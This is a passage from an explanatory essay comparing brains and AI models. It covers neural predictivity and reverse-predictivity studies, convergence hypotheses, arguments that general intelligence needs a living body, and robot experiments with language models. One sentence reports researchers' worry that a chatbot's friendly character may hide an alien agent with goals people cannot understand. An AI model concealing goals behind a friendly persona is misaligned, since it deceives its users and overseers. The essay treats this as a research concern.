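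| Feature | Brain | Transformer | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | Brief electrical pulses and many chemicals | Numbers that pass from layer to layer | Designed, but only the weighted sum |
| Recurrence | Loops within and between regions | None inside the network, though its output returns as input | Mostly absent |
| Learning rule | Unknown | Backpropagation | Disputed |
| Memory | Several systems, including one for single events | Fixed weights and the current text | Similar uses, different means |
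| Learning after training | Continuous | Usually none in the weights | Absent |
| Training data | Perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, with sight, sound and touch | Trillions of words, often with images | Absent |
| Energy | About 20 watts | About 10 kilowatts for a large server | Absent |
| Body | Yes | No, unless it controls a robot | Absent |
| Internal representations | Patterns of activity that stand for objects and words | Patterns of numbers that stand for objects and words | Partial, and appeared in training |

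Engineers took the weighted sum from McCulloch and Pitts's neuron and left out the timing of the pulses. This may make networks less efficient, but in principle it doesn't limit what they can compute. Antikythera's *Ourselves* cites theorems showing that a larger network of simple nodes can approximate a network of complex spiking neurons. The theorems guarantee that such a network exists, but they don't give its size or a way to train it.

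The lack of recurrence seems to matter more, at least for models of vision. The inferior temporal cortex (IT) is a late stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Its earliest responses to a picture depend mainly on signals travelling forward from the eye, while its later responses can also reflect signals that have passed through loops. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compares object-recognition networks with IT neurons during passive viewing and during a task. The networks predicted the neurons' responses less well during the task, and the drop was much greater 170 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared than at 70 to 100 milliseconds.

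Adding recurrence can improve the match. *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* describes a recurrent network that learned to predict its next visual input. Its correlation with neurons in the mouse visual cortex, corrected for noise, was 0.242, compared with 0.189 for a simple baseline without learned features. It also reproduced how those neurons connect to their neighbours better than the other models did. A perfect model would score 1, so the network still missed most of the neurons' activity.

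Neuroscientists disagree about which learning rule the brain uses, because real neurons have no obvious way to send errors backwards as backpropagation does. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* proposes a way, in which some cortical neurons carry the errors. In simulation, such a circuit closely approximates backpropagation and performs well, though the paper describes the hypothesis as still controversial.

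In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026), researchers at Meta looked for signs of backpropagation in the human brain. They recorded blood flow and magnetic fields in people's brains while they looked at pictures. The activity that moves forward through trained image networks lines up with the order of the brain's visual regions, but the error signals that backpropagation sends backward do not line up in the same way. This suggests that brains and networks can reach similar representations by different learning rules. The evidence is not conclusive, because people looking at pictures may not be learning much and so may produce few error signals.

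The differences in memory are clearer. Someone who learns a colleague's name on Monday can usually recall it on Friday because connections in the brain have changed. A transformer's weights normally stay the same after training, so to remember new information it depends on workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues criticise, such as long input texts and search tools.

The figures for data and energy are rough, and comparing them directly somewhat understates the machine's efficiency. A large server draws as much power as 500 brains, but it answers many people at once. A child hears few words but also sees and handles what the words refer to, and starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

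Nobody designed the last similarity in the table. Networks that learn to process pictures often develop units that respond to edges at a particular angle, as many neurons in the visual cortex do. They can also make the same mistakes we do. Slight alterations to a picture can make an image network misclassify it bizarrely, and according to Antikythera, researchers showed in 2022 that such pictures could fool the primate visual system in the same way and to the same degree. Many people had once taken the networks' errors as proof that they were nothing like biological vision.

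### How researchers measure likeness

Neural predictivity is how well the activity inside a model predicts recorded brain activity for the same inputs. To measure it, researchers show a monkey and a network the same pictures. For each neuron they then look for a weighted sum of the network's units that reproduces its responses:

*r̂*(*s*) = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁(*s*) + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ(*s*)

Here *r̂*(*s*) is the predicted response to picture *s*, *a*₁(*s*) to *a*ₙ(*s*) are the activities of the network's units, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from fitting. The researchers fit the weights on some of the pictures and test the predictions on the rest, because a network with thousands of units could otherwise match almost any set of responses by chance.

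A neuron doesn't respond identically each time the same picture appears, so even a perfect model would make errors. The best score that this noise allows is the noise ceiling. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, used responses from 168 recording sites in macaque IT, averaged over 50 showings of each picture. To estimate the noise, they split the showings in half and calculated how well the two halves agreed. They corrected the score in this way:

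score = 100 · (*r* / √(*ρ*₁*ρ*₂))²

In this formula, *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, and *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the reliabilities of the two things being compared. If *r* is 0.6, the neuron's reliability is 0.8, and the network's is 1 because it gives the same output every time, the score is 45%. Without the correction, it would be 36%, because the neuron's noise would be counted as the model's error.

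A different method, representational similarity analysis, needs no fitting. It measures how similar a system's responses to different inputs are. Suppose a network's responses to a dog and a cat are 2 units apart, those to a dog and a truck 9, and those to a cat and a truck 8. If the corresponding distances in a brain are 10, 45 and 40, the match is perfect, because every distance is five times as large. The method works for systems with different numbers of units, but it can hide differences between individual units because it compares only the distances.

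### When better models stopped being better matches

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. According to *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, their best fit accounted for more than 54% of the variance in neural responses to pictures, although they had never trained the network on brain data. It was therefore natural to expect that as engineers improved their image software, it would also become a better model of the brain.

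Pouya Bashivan and colleagues later tested such a model beyond existing data by using it to design textured patterns for particular neurons in V4, an earlier stage than IT. The patterns made the neurons fire 39% faster than the most effective natural pictures had, which would be unlikely if the model matched the brain only superficially.

The trend did not last. In 2023 Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues reported that image networks had become progressively worse models of IT as their accuracy rose. The most accurate networks relied on different parts of a picture from those that drove IT neurons. Networks are trained to give the right label by whatever means work, and once they are about as accurate as people, further gains may come from clues that primates ignore. Linsley's group reversed the decline by also training networks to use the features that people use, so a network can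 be accurate and still resemble the brain, though accuracy alone doesn't ensure that it will.

How well a network fits brain activity also depends on the pictures used to test it. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* tests 38 networks on V4 neurons and finds that the fit differs between pictures of an object against a natural background and abstract synthetic patterns. Training directly on brain recordings doesn't make the fit perfect. *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?* examines a network trained on a very large set of mouse recordings and puts the limit on such models' noise-corrected correlation at about 70%. A good model can also be small. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* reports that Benjamin Cowley and colleagues started with large networks that predicted macaque neurons well and developed a much smaller one that was easier to understand.

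Martin Schrimpf, who has spent years comparing models with brains, says in Quanta Magazine's *How AI models are helping to understand and control the brain* (2025) that the exercise is basically the same as comparing two human brains, whose activity researchers can find to be similar. That is a fair reason to call a model's activity similar to a brain's, but it does not show that the model works as the brain does.

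*On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) examines how researchers infer that a network works like the brain from its success in predicting brain activity. A network that worked like the brain would presumably predict its activity, but a network that worked differently could predict it too. The Transmitter's *Trading places* concludes that researchers have to change parts of a system and see which predictions still hold. Bashivan's experiment changed only the pictures, so it is good evidence about what the neurons respond to but weaker evidence about how they do it.

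Another remedy is to choose pictures that help distinguish between models. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte of Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute points out that if several models tell faces apart equally well, ordinary photographs can't show which of them does it the way we do. He and others therefore use AI to design pictures for which the models produce different results, then show those pictures to people or animals.

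The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars to train networks on huge amounts of brain data. In November 2026 two neuroscientists, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault, were still debating in print whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it.

### Predicting the model from the monkey

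Neural predictivity has a more basic weakness, which is that it measures only how well the network predicts the brain, not how well the brain predicts the network. Suppose a network has three features, A, B and C, which vary independently from picture to picture, and a monkey's brain has only A and B. The network can still predict every neuron perfectly, because the fit will give C a weight of zero. It scores 100%, just as it would without C.

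If researchers instead predict the network from the neurons, they succeed with A and B but fail completely with C, so the average score is 67%. With eight extra features instead of one, the forward score would still be 100%, but the reverse score would be 20%. A bigger network can therefore still score as brain-like on the usual measure even when most of its features have no counterpart in the brain.

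Kohitij Kar's group at York University in Toronto turned this idea into a test. Sabine Muzellec, Kar and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, *Reverse Predictivity*, and published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. They used recordings of how macaque IT responded to pictures. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the pictures were 1,320 natural or realistic images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, faces, chairs and planes, and 300 outlines, drawings and artistic versions of the same objects.

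Some image networks explained about 50% of the variance in the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, but many of the networks' units could not be predicted from those neurons. This may be because electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of IT, so neurons that match those units could exist but not have been recorded. Researchers tested this explanation by comparing monkeys with each other. Recordings from two monkeys are equally incomplete, yet each animal's neurons predicted the other's about equally well. The asymmetry therefore seems to reflect a real difference between networks and monkeys.

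The size of the gap depends on the network. According to a postdoctoral seminar account of the work, larger capacity and training on a single task raised the forward score but lowered the reverse one, while training on several useful tasks improved both. By contrast, Linsley found that even the forward score falls as accuracy rises. The two results may not conflict, because the networks and methods differed. Neither supports the old expectation that better image software will automatically be more like a brain.

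Kostousov and colleagues measured the gap in SimCLR, a method that trains a network to tell when two altered pictures come from the same original. Using 3,200 pictures, they found that the neurons accounted for only 12% of the variance in the network's units. They combined the forward score *F* and the reverse score *R* in a single figure that penalises a difference between them:

combined score = 2*FR* / (*F* + *R*)

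The network with features A, B and C would get 80%, and the one with eight extra features 33%. SimCLR got about 20%.

Kostousov and colleagues then tried to raise that figure without training on brain data. A network's activity can be split into independent patterns, ranked by how much of the variation each explains. The share of variation explained by pattern number *i* falls roughly as *i*^(−α). If α is 1, the second pattern explains half as much as the first, and if α is 1.5, it explains about a third as much. They added a penalty to training that pushed α towards a chosen value. The reverse score rose from 12% to 29% and the combined score rose to about 31%, while the forward score fell.

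This shows that part of the mismatch comes from how a network spreads out its activity, which engineers can change. But the largest gain came with α between 1.2 and 1.6, whereas earlier researchers had reported about 1 for the visual cortex. Some of the improvement may have come from making the network simpler, and so easier to predict, without making it much more like a monkey's brain.

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) makes the forward test stricter. It first works out what kind of mapping links one animal's neurons to another's, then compares models with brains using only that kind. Some models still predict brain activity well on this stricter test, particularly networks in which nearby units respond to similar things, as nearby neurons do in the cortex. A model can apparently predict well and also have the right mechanism, but a high score on the usual test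 doesn't establish that it does.

Features found in an artificial neural network but not in the brain pose a difficulty for the claim that a general intelligence must share the brain's architecture. Kar thinks that today's systems solve visual tasks partly with strategies the brain may not use. If so, there is more than one way to recognise a zebra. Finding such a feature doesn't prove this, because the network might not rely on it. Researchers would have to remove the feature and see whether performance fell. Muzellec, Kar and colleagues found that the features networks share with the brain predict behaviour better than the others, which is some evidence that the shared features contribute more to the abilities we care about.

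### One representation of the world

Some researchers expect the similarities to increase as models improve. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models tend towards the same statistical representation of reality, even when trained on different kinds of data for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a dog asleep on a sofa and a sentence describing it are like two shadows of the same scene, so a model trained on pictures and a model trained on text might both learn about that scene.

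*Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, 2024) tested how well AI models could predict the visual activity that 1,000 captioned photographs evoked in four people and six macaques. Image models received the photographs, and language models received only the captions. The language models could predict activity in the later stages of the visual system, and the pattern of results was very similar in both species. Macaques don't use language, so the match can't depend on the brain having learned any.

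The evidence against the hypothesis partly concerns how researchers measure convergence. Larger models can score higher on similarity measures just because they are larger. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Gröger, Wen and Brbić that corrects for this. After the correction, the evidence that models converge on the same overall arrangement of items was much weaker, but the models still matched in which items were close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Similarly, a metro map correctly shows which stations are next to each other but badly distorts distances across the city.

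Convergence between models and people is also incomplete. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, but people can easily tell who was bitten. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports a brain imaging study in *eLife* which suggests that when meaning depends on word order in this way, language models organise it differently from people. The models still have the information, since they can usually answer a question about who bit whom.

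Models can converge on an answer that differs from the human one. In Guo and colleagues' test, when five or more models failed a question, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Models from competing companies misread the same pictures in the same way, but people did not.

### Language models as alien minds

Other researchers emphasise the differences. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has described advanced AI as an "alien mind". Pierucci and colleagues explain that the phrase refers to AI's origin in a process fundamentally unlike biological cognition, and to its mixture of abilities, which no single scale can compare with ours. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the miscounted mugs fit this description well. But the description is mostly about where the systems came from and what they can do, so their internal workings could still be a good deal like a brain's.

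"Alien" also has other meanings. Some researchers worry that behind a chatbot's friendly character is an alien agent with goals we can't understand. Others use the word for scientific ideas that human researchers would probably never have thought of but could understand once shown them.

Pierucci and colleagues go further and propose that a model may use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. Researchers might locate such a distinction, switch it on and off, and record its effects without being able to say what it means. Part of their case is mathematical. Finite descriptions can be numbered with whole numbers, like the programs in Yampolskiy's list of minds. If a model's internal states formed a continuous space, the possible properties of those states would outnumber the whole numbers, so most of them would have no finite description.

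The mathematics is correct but shows very little about AI, because the same argument applies to the states of a brain or the temperature of a cup of tea, which also have more possible properties than anyone could describe. The important question is whether a trained model *uses* an indescribable property, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can answer it. It is reasonable to look for such properties among features that appear in networks but not in monkeys, though a feature missing from a monkey's visual cortex can still be easy for a person to describe.

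Convergence and alienness can therefore coexist in one model. Pierucci and colleagues mention a hypothesis that features shared by many independently trained networks are the most likely to match human brain activity, while features peculiar to one network need not match anything. If so, a model would be brain-like in some parts and alien in others, and a researcher who sampled only one part would misjudge the whole.

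### Convergence without biology

Even strong convergence would not show that intelligence has to be biological, because brains and AI models also learn from the same world. Pierucci and colleagues cite work showing that language models arrange the months in a circle and use the circle to do calendar arithmetic. They don't need a brain to do this, because months repeat and a circle is a convenient way to represent anything that repeats. Conwell explains the captions result similarly, suggesting that the visual world has a statistical structure and that language reflects it.

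The similarity between models and brains may instead come from shared data. People chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, so a model trained on that material reflects their choices about what is worth noticing. Companies also train their models on much of the same internet data, which could explain why competing models agree and even make the same mistakes. The macaque results are evidence against an explanation based purely on language, but they can't show whether the similarity comes from the structure of the world or from people's choices about what to photograph and describe.

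Researchers could test this by training models on data that nobody selected, such as continuous recordings from cameras on wild animals, and checking whether the same representations appeared. If they did, the world would be the more likely cause, and engineers could expect some brain-like representations in any system that understood its surroundings well, even if its design copied nothing from a brain.

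## Arguments that general intelligence needs a living body or brain

Today's language models can do research mathematics without living cells or a body of their own. Anyone who thinks general intelligence needs biology has to name something these systems lack and explain why no later machine could have it. Candidates include a kind of complexity that mathematics can't capture, the way living things maintain themselves, and a body that acts in the world. In July 2026 a lawyer in New Delhi proposed a list of requirements, only a few of them biological.

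### Minds too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument of their 2022 book that AGI is mathematically impossible:

1. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, a living person in a natural and social environment.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. A computer can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
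4. No computer can therefore reproduce human intelligence, so AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean one that keeps evolving, never settles into equilibrium, reacts differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. They are materialists, so they don't claim that the mind contains anything non-physical. They also don't think faster computers would help, because the computers would still have no adequate model to run.

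Their main support for premise 2 is that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once:

lim (*T* → ∞) (1/*T*) ∫ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*], with the integral running from time 0 to *T*

The left side is the average of a quantity *X* over time in a single case, and the right side is its average over all possible cases. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters in which the two differ. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins half the rounds loses about 5% a round on average, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. Almost everyone eventually goes broke, and the average grows only because a few lucky players become very rich.

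They see a similar weakness in machine learning. Developers expect a network that does well on its training examples to do well on new cases, because they assume those cases will resemble the examples. If the world keeps changing in ways that never repeat, good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

But non-ergodicity alone doesn't stop a program from acting well. In Peters's gamble, a program that stakes only a quarter of its money each round gains about 0.6% a round, since √(1.125 × 0.9) ≈ 1.006. Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems lack this simple gamble's regular patterns. But a person couldn't learn anything from a situation without recurring patterns either. By their account, even a heated bottle of water is non-ergodic, yet anyone can predict that it will boil.

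The bigger problem for the argument is that humans act well in a complex world, though nobody's brain contains a complete mathematical model of the economy or of other people. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as responding adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which they think human brains can do. Doing so evidently doesn't require a complete model, so it is unclear why a machine would need one. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that brains don't work by running models at all. That may be true, but it is a claim about brains that the mathematics of complex systems doesn't establish.

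The conclusion also assumes that building an intelligence means reproducing a human one. A chess program can beat Magnus Carlsen without containing a model of him. Evolution produced human intelligence without modelling anything, and AI developers don't write down equations for intelligence before training a network. Landgrebe and Smith regard the trained network as an implicit model, and they accept that language models are good partial models of syntax. How capable partial models can become is then an empirical question.

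Their argument gives biology no special role, either. They think all inanimate nature is complex in the same sense, so premise 3 wouldn't apply to an artificial device that was a complex system rather than a program.

Critics also point to rising test scores, but Landgrebe and Smith reply that many of the tests are unreliable. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found signs that models from several companies had seen some of the solutions in training. Leading models at first scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that isn't public, compared with more than 70% on the older test, although the new problems were also harder.

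Errors in benchmarks are a good reason to distrust particular scores, but some of the faulty tests rejected correct solutions, which made the models look worse than they were. Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed benchmarks can't show that AGI is impossible.

They predict that machines will fail on text sequences absent from their training material. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released six weeks after their restatement, is a clear counterexample, since nobody could have put it in the training data. They could reply that mathematics has explicit rules and everyday life does not. That reply is fair, and it means the physical world is a better place to test their prediction.

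### Simulating a brain

Some materialists think physics already answers Landgrebe and Smith. Their argument is that a computer can simulate any physical process, including whatever goes on in a brain:

1. The brain is a finite physical system that obeys physical laws.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system to any accuracy.
3. A computer could therefore, in principle, do whatever a brain does.

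Premise 2 is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. It extends the Church–Turing thesis to cover physical systems as well as calculations. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary computer can't satisfy the principle for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended.

Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is only a conjecture. They are right, but the lack of a proof that AGI is possible does not show that it is impossible.

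Their next objection is practical and much stronger. Simulating a brain exactly would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and everything the brain exchanges with its surroundings, which nobody can measure. Storing the state on an ordinary computer would also be difficult, because a full quantum description of *n* particles with two states each takes 2ⁿ numbers. For only 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer could avoid this storage problem, but it would still need the measurements.

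A simulation could leave out most of this detail. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so simulating each neuron as a single unit would take about a thousand trillion times fewer parts than simulating every particle. But nobody knows how much detail about each neuron a simulation could leave out and still reproduce the brain's abilities.

Accuracy is a separate problem. Suppose a simulation starts with an error of one part in a billion, and the error doubles every tenth of a second. After thirty doublings, or three seconds, the error is as large as the quantity being simulated. The simulated brain would soon be thinking something different from the original. This would prevent anyone from using it to predict what a particular person will say next week, but it matters much less for building an intelligent machine. Drinking a slightly different cup of coffee would also have changed the real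 brain's later thoughts, and its owner would have been just as intelligent.

That also weakens Landgrebe and Smith's last objection, that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events and could not predict an open environment. A simulated brain with a camera and a microphone would not need to predict everything, because it could respond to events as they happened, just as people do.

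The simulation argument therefore removes one reason to think that a machine could never be generally intelligent, but it doesn't show that anyone could afford to build one this way. Landgrebe and Smith are right to distinguish what is possible in principle from what people can do in practice. The same distinction limits their conclusion, because the lack of a method today doesn't mean that nobody will ever find one.

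### New uses for a screwdriver

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) give biology a much larger role. Their argument concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to an agent with goals. For example, a step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry.

1. A general intelligence must be able to find new affordances, such as new uses for familiar objects.
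2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use can't be deduced from another.
3. An algorithm can find only what its makers put into its categories and rules, or what follows from them.
4. Only an agent with goals of its own has affordances, and only living things have such goals, because they maintain themselves.
5. Algorithms therefore can't find new affordances, so no algorithm can be a general intelligence.

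Self-maintenance means that an organism's parts sustain one another. For example, enzymes drive the chemical reactions that keep a cell alive, and the living cell makes more enzymes. Because an organism can fail at this and die, some things are good for it and others bad. Roli and colleagues think goals originate in this difference, even in bacteria. A computer program has nothing comparable at stake, which is also why the agency measure discussed earlier gives AI systems such low scores.

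Roli and colleagues give the example of a screwdriver, which is made for turning screws but which people also use to open cans of paint, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. They compare a program's possibilities to those of LEGO bricks, which fit together in an enormous number of ways that their makers have fixed in advance. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can join the bricks in other ways and cut them into new shapes, so nobody can then list all the possibilities.

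Premise 2 is true, but it doesn't support the conclusion. A system doesn't need a complete list of uses to find one more. Nobody can list every English sentence, yet people and programs produce new ones. To find that a screwdriver can open a paint can, a system only has to notice that the lid needs a thin, stiff lever and that the screwdriver is thin and stiff.

Roli and colleagues anticipate this. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block as a tool. By moving around at random, it might discover that the block is hard and sharp, but they ask how it would know that this matters and that being able to push the block to the left does not. They agree that a program could work out the answer if it already had three facts: the block has hard, sharp corners, such corners break breakable things, and coconuts are breakable. In their view this wouldn't be a discovery,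 because the program's makers would have supplied the answer in advance.

Two papers describe ways a machine could learn or use such facts without being given a list of uses. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) describes robots that learn affordances by building a model of how the world changes when they act. *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) proposes a procedure in which an agent infers what it could do with an object and chooses the action with the best predicted result.

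Roli and colleagues also reply that a learning program's design and training implicitly fix its categories, and that its designers choose what counts as success. But if "implicitly" covers everything a system might learn from its training and later experience, premise 3 no longer rules anything out. A person's discoveries are implicit in the same sense in their brain, their upbringing and what they happen to see.

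An unfamiliar world is a better test of a language model than asking it for uses of a screwdriver, because the internet is full of those. ARC-AGI-3, made by ARC Prize, is a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra built working models of unfamiliar game mechanics, invented a compact notation for its notes and made its own tools. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that an algorithm can only use categories that its makers gave it.

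It doesn't settle the matter because, as the trade magazine R&D World points out, the games are bounded and deterministic. The magazine also describes AI agents that worked as independent researchers for six days, each with a budget of $3,000. They reviewed the literature, ran experiments and wrote papers, but they repeatedly pursued weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected the results. Johannes Jaeger, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, probably wouldn't be surprised. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), a July podcast episode, he discusses the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a basic difference between organisms and AI. The agents' failures fit that view, though many human researchers also pursue weak hypotheses.

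Jaeger's explanation is that nothing matters to an algorithm. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) he contrasts the "large world" of organisms, where information is scarce and problems are ill-defined, with the small, predefined world of a program. But an agent can be good at solving someone else's problem. A plumber who stops a leak with a cork and some tape is pursuing the customer's goal, and may not care about the ceiling. Jaeger could reply that the plumber learned what matters from a lifetime of having needs. That may explain how people acquire judgment, but it doesn't show that a machine can't acquire it in another way.

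In another part of premise 4, Roli and colleagues say that an AI system's actions don't arise from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objects that this sounds like memory, which language models have in their weights and in the text they are working on. The objection is correct but incomplete, because a network's training affects everything it does, but the network doesn't maintain or repair its own weights as a cell maintains itself.

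Roli and colleagues concede that algorithms might achieve "quite impressive and general abilities" without being true AGI. They also accept that experiments may be unable to distinguish a sophisticated imitation of a living agent from a real one, and they defend their view on the grounds that it explains more about organisms. But under any definition based on ability, an algorithm that behaved indistinguishably from a general intelligence would count as AGI. Their argument therefore gives little reason to expect a limit on what machines can do, though it may help us understand life.

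### Whether meaning needs a body

Other supporters of the necessity claim think that the missing ingredient is a body:

1. To understand a word, a system must connect it to the thing it refers to, not only to other words.
2. Only an agent that senses and acts through a body can make this connection.
3. Common sense, and therefore general intelligence, depends on understanding of this kind.
4. General intelligence therefore needs a body.

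Bakshi (2026) reviews the evidence for these premises in *What General Intelligence Requires*. In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared a system that only handles symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued in 1999 that people build even abstract ideas from bodily experience. For example, English speakers "grasp" an argument, and they use "rise" for an increase in price because more of something usually makes a higher pile.

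A language model trained only on text can pick up that "fire" often appears near "smoke" and "heat", but it has had no sensory contact with a fire. Developers now train many models on pictures too. Harnad argued in 2024 that adding pictures only replaces the Chinese–Chinese dictionary with a Chinese–image one, because the system encodes the pictures as statistics. That seems too strict, because a brain also encodes what the eye sees, in patterns of nerve activity, and a camera image of a fire has a physical connection to the fire that a definition of "fire" lacks.

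Premise 2 is ambiguous because "body" could mean anything that senses and acts, such as a factory arm with a camera, or only a living thing that can go hungry or bleed. Harnad's dictionary supports, at most, the need for sensors and perhaps the ability to act. The case for a *living* body rests on other evidence, such as Antonio Damasio's patients. They could still reason logically, but they had lost access to the bodily signals that normally accompany a choice, and they made bad decisions. This shows that people use such signals to weigh their options, but it doesn't rule out a machine doing so in another way.

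Experiments in which language models control robots can help separate the two meanings, since these robots have sensors and motors but are not alive. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) connected models from several companies to a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid, and simulated and real four-legged robots. The models mostly failed when they had to move the joints directly. None ever got the humanoid to stand up from the floor, and the best model completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks with the arm, such as putting a plate on a stove. Berman and colleagues even paused the simulation while the models decided what to do. Controlling the legged robots in real time would need about 83 decisions a second, and the models manage fewer than one.

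The models did much better when a separate network, already trained to control the robot, handled the movements. They were also poor at keeping track of where the robot was. A compass that gave the robot's heading in degrees helped every model with navigation. A cursor that the model could place on an object to read its distance raised one model's success with the arm from 6% to 32%. With the real robot, no model completed a single loop of the office corridors. One model treated a small bin as safely to the robot's left, and the robot walked into it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

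Berman and colleagues also replaced the camera images with detailed written descriptions. Older models did better with the descriptions, but newer ones did slightly worse. The newer models were evidently getting something from the images that the descriptions left out, which would be surprising if these systems only connected words to other words.

The models have improved quickly since July. In October, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) described how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with very good results by the fifth attempt.

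Some of this works without training on demonstrations of the task. Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, applied a software engineering system to robot manipulation without modifying it. The system works on a physical task much as it debugs code, by trying something, looking at the result and trying again. This is evidence against another of Landgrebe and Smith's claims, that machines can't acquire practical skill because nobody could ever supply the right training data. A system that can practise produces its own data. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test built around such practice. Each model tries household and industrial tasks five times each with a simulated humanoid, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then faces new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

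Playground, a company that evaluates robots, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that general language models ranked first and second in its index by late November, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. On five benchmarks, the best system could complete 43% of the tasks at least four times out of five, up from 25% three months earlier. Robots are still slow, though, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

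General models are particularly weak at fine handling. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, describes a simulated contest in which four general models beat specialised robot controllers at following instructions and understanding space. But all four lost to a specialised controller at more complex actions such as opening doors and pouring. In one attempt, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly once someone told it to hold the handles.

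The pot example gives a little support to Roli and colleagues' argument, because the model identified the object but missed the obvious way to use it. It also supports the idea that reading about the world isn't a complete substitute for handling things. But one sentence of advice fixed the problem, and no part of the robot had to be alive. The evidence so far suggests that a system needs sensors and practice to be good at physical tasks, but it doesn't support the claim that the system needs a living body.

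How much the robot results matter for AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their definition, so under it the results are mainly relevant to whether the models understand what they read. If the definition covers everything people can do, the robots' clumsiness is a serious gap in generality.

### Twenty-three requirements

Subhomoy Bakshi, the New Delhi lawyer, lists 23 properties in eight groups, and bodies and grounding are only two of them. He draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and keeps a property only if at least two independent traditions support it. He started with thirty candidates and merged some of them to reach 23.

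| Group | Properties | Biological? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | Representing the world as concepts, allocating limited attention, causal reasoning, curiosity | No |
| Identity and continuity | Continuity over time, a model of oneself, stable meanings | No |
| Learning and knowledge | Narrative reasoning, error correction, building new knowledge on old, cultural transmission | No |
| Social systems | Social intelligence, structured disagreement | No |
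| Institutional systems | Taking part in institutions, interpretation, shared meaning and oversight | No |
| Economics and evolution | Reasoning about incentives, robustness from natural selection | The second, in origin |
| Human foundations | Embodiment, emotion and valuation, forming one's own goals | Yes |
| Environment and context | Symbol grounding, planning over long periods | No |

Bakshi places only the three human foundations at the biological level. His argument runs like this:

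1. General intelligence needs all of these properties.
2. None of them reduces to another, because they belong to different levels of description or are distinct properties at the same level.
3. Progress on one therefore doesn't automatically bring progress on the others.
4. No single advance in design, and no amount of scaling alone, can therefore produce AGI.

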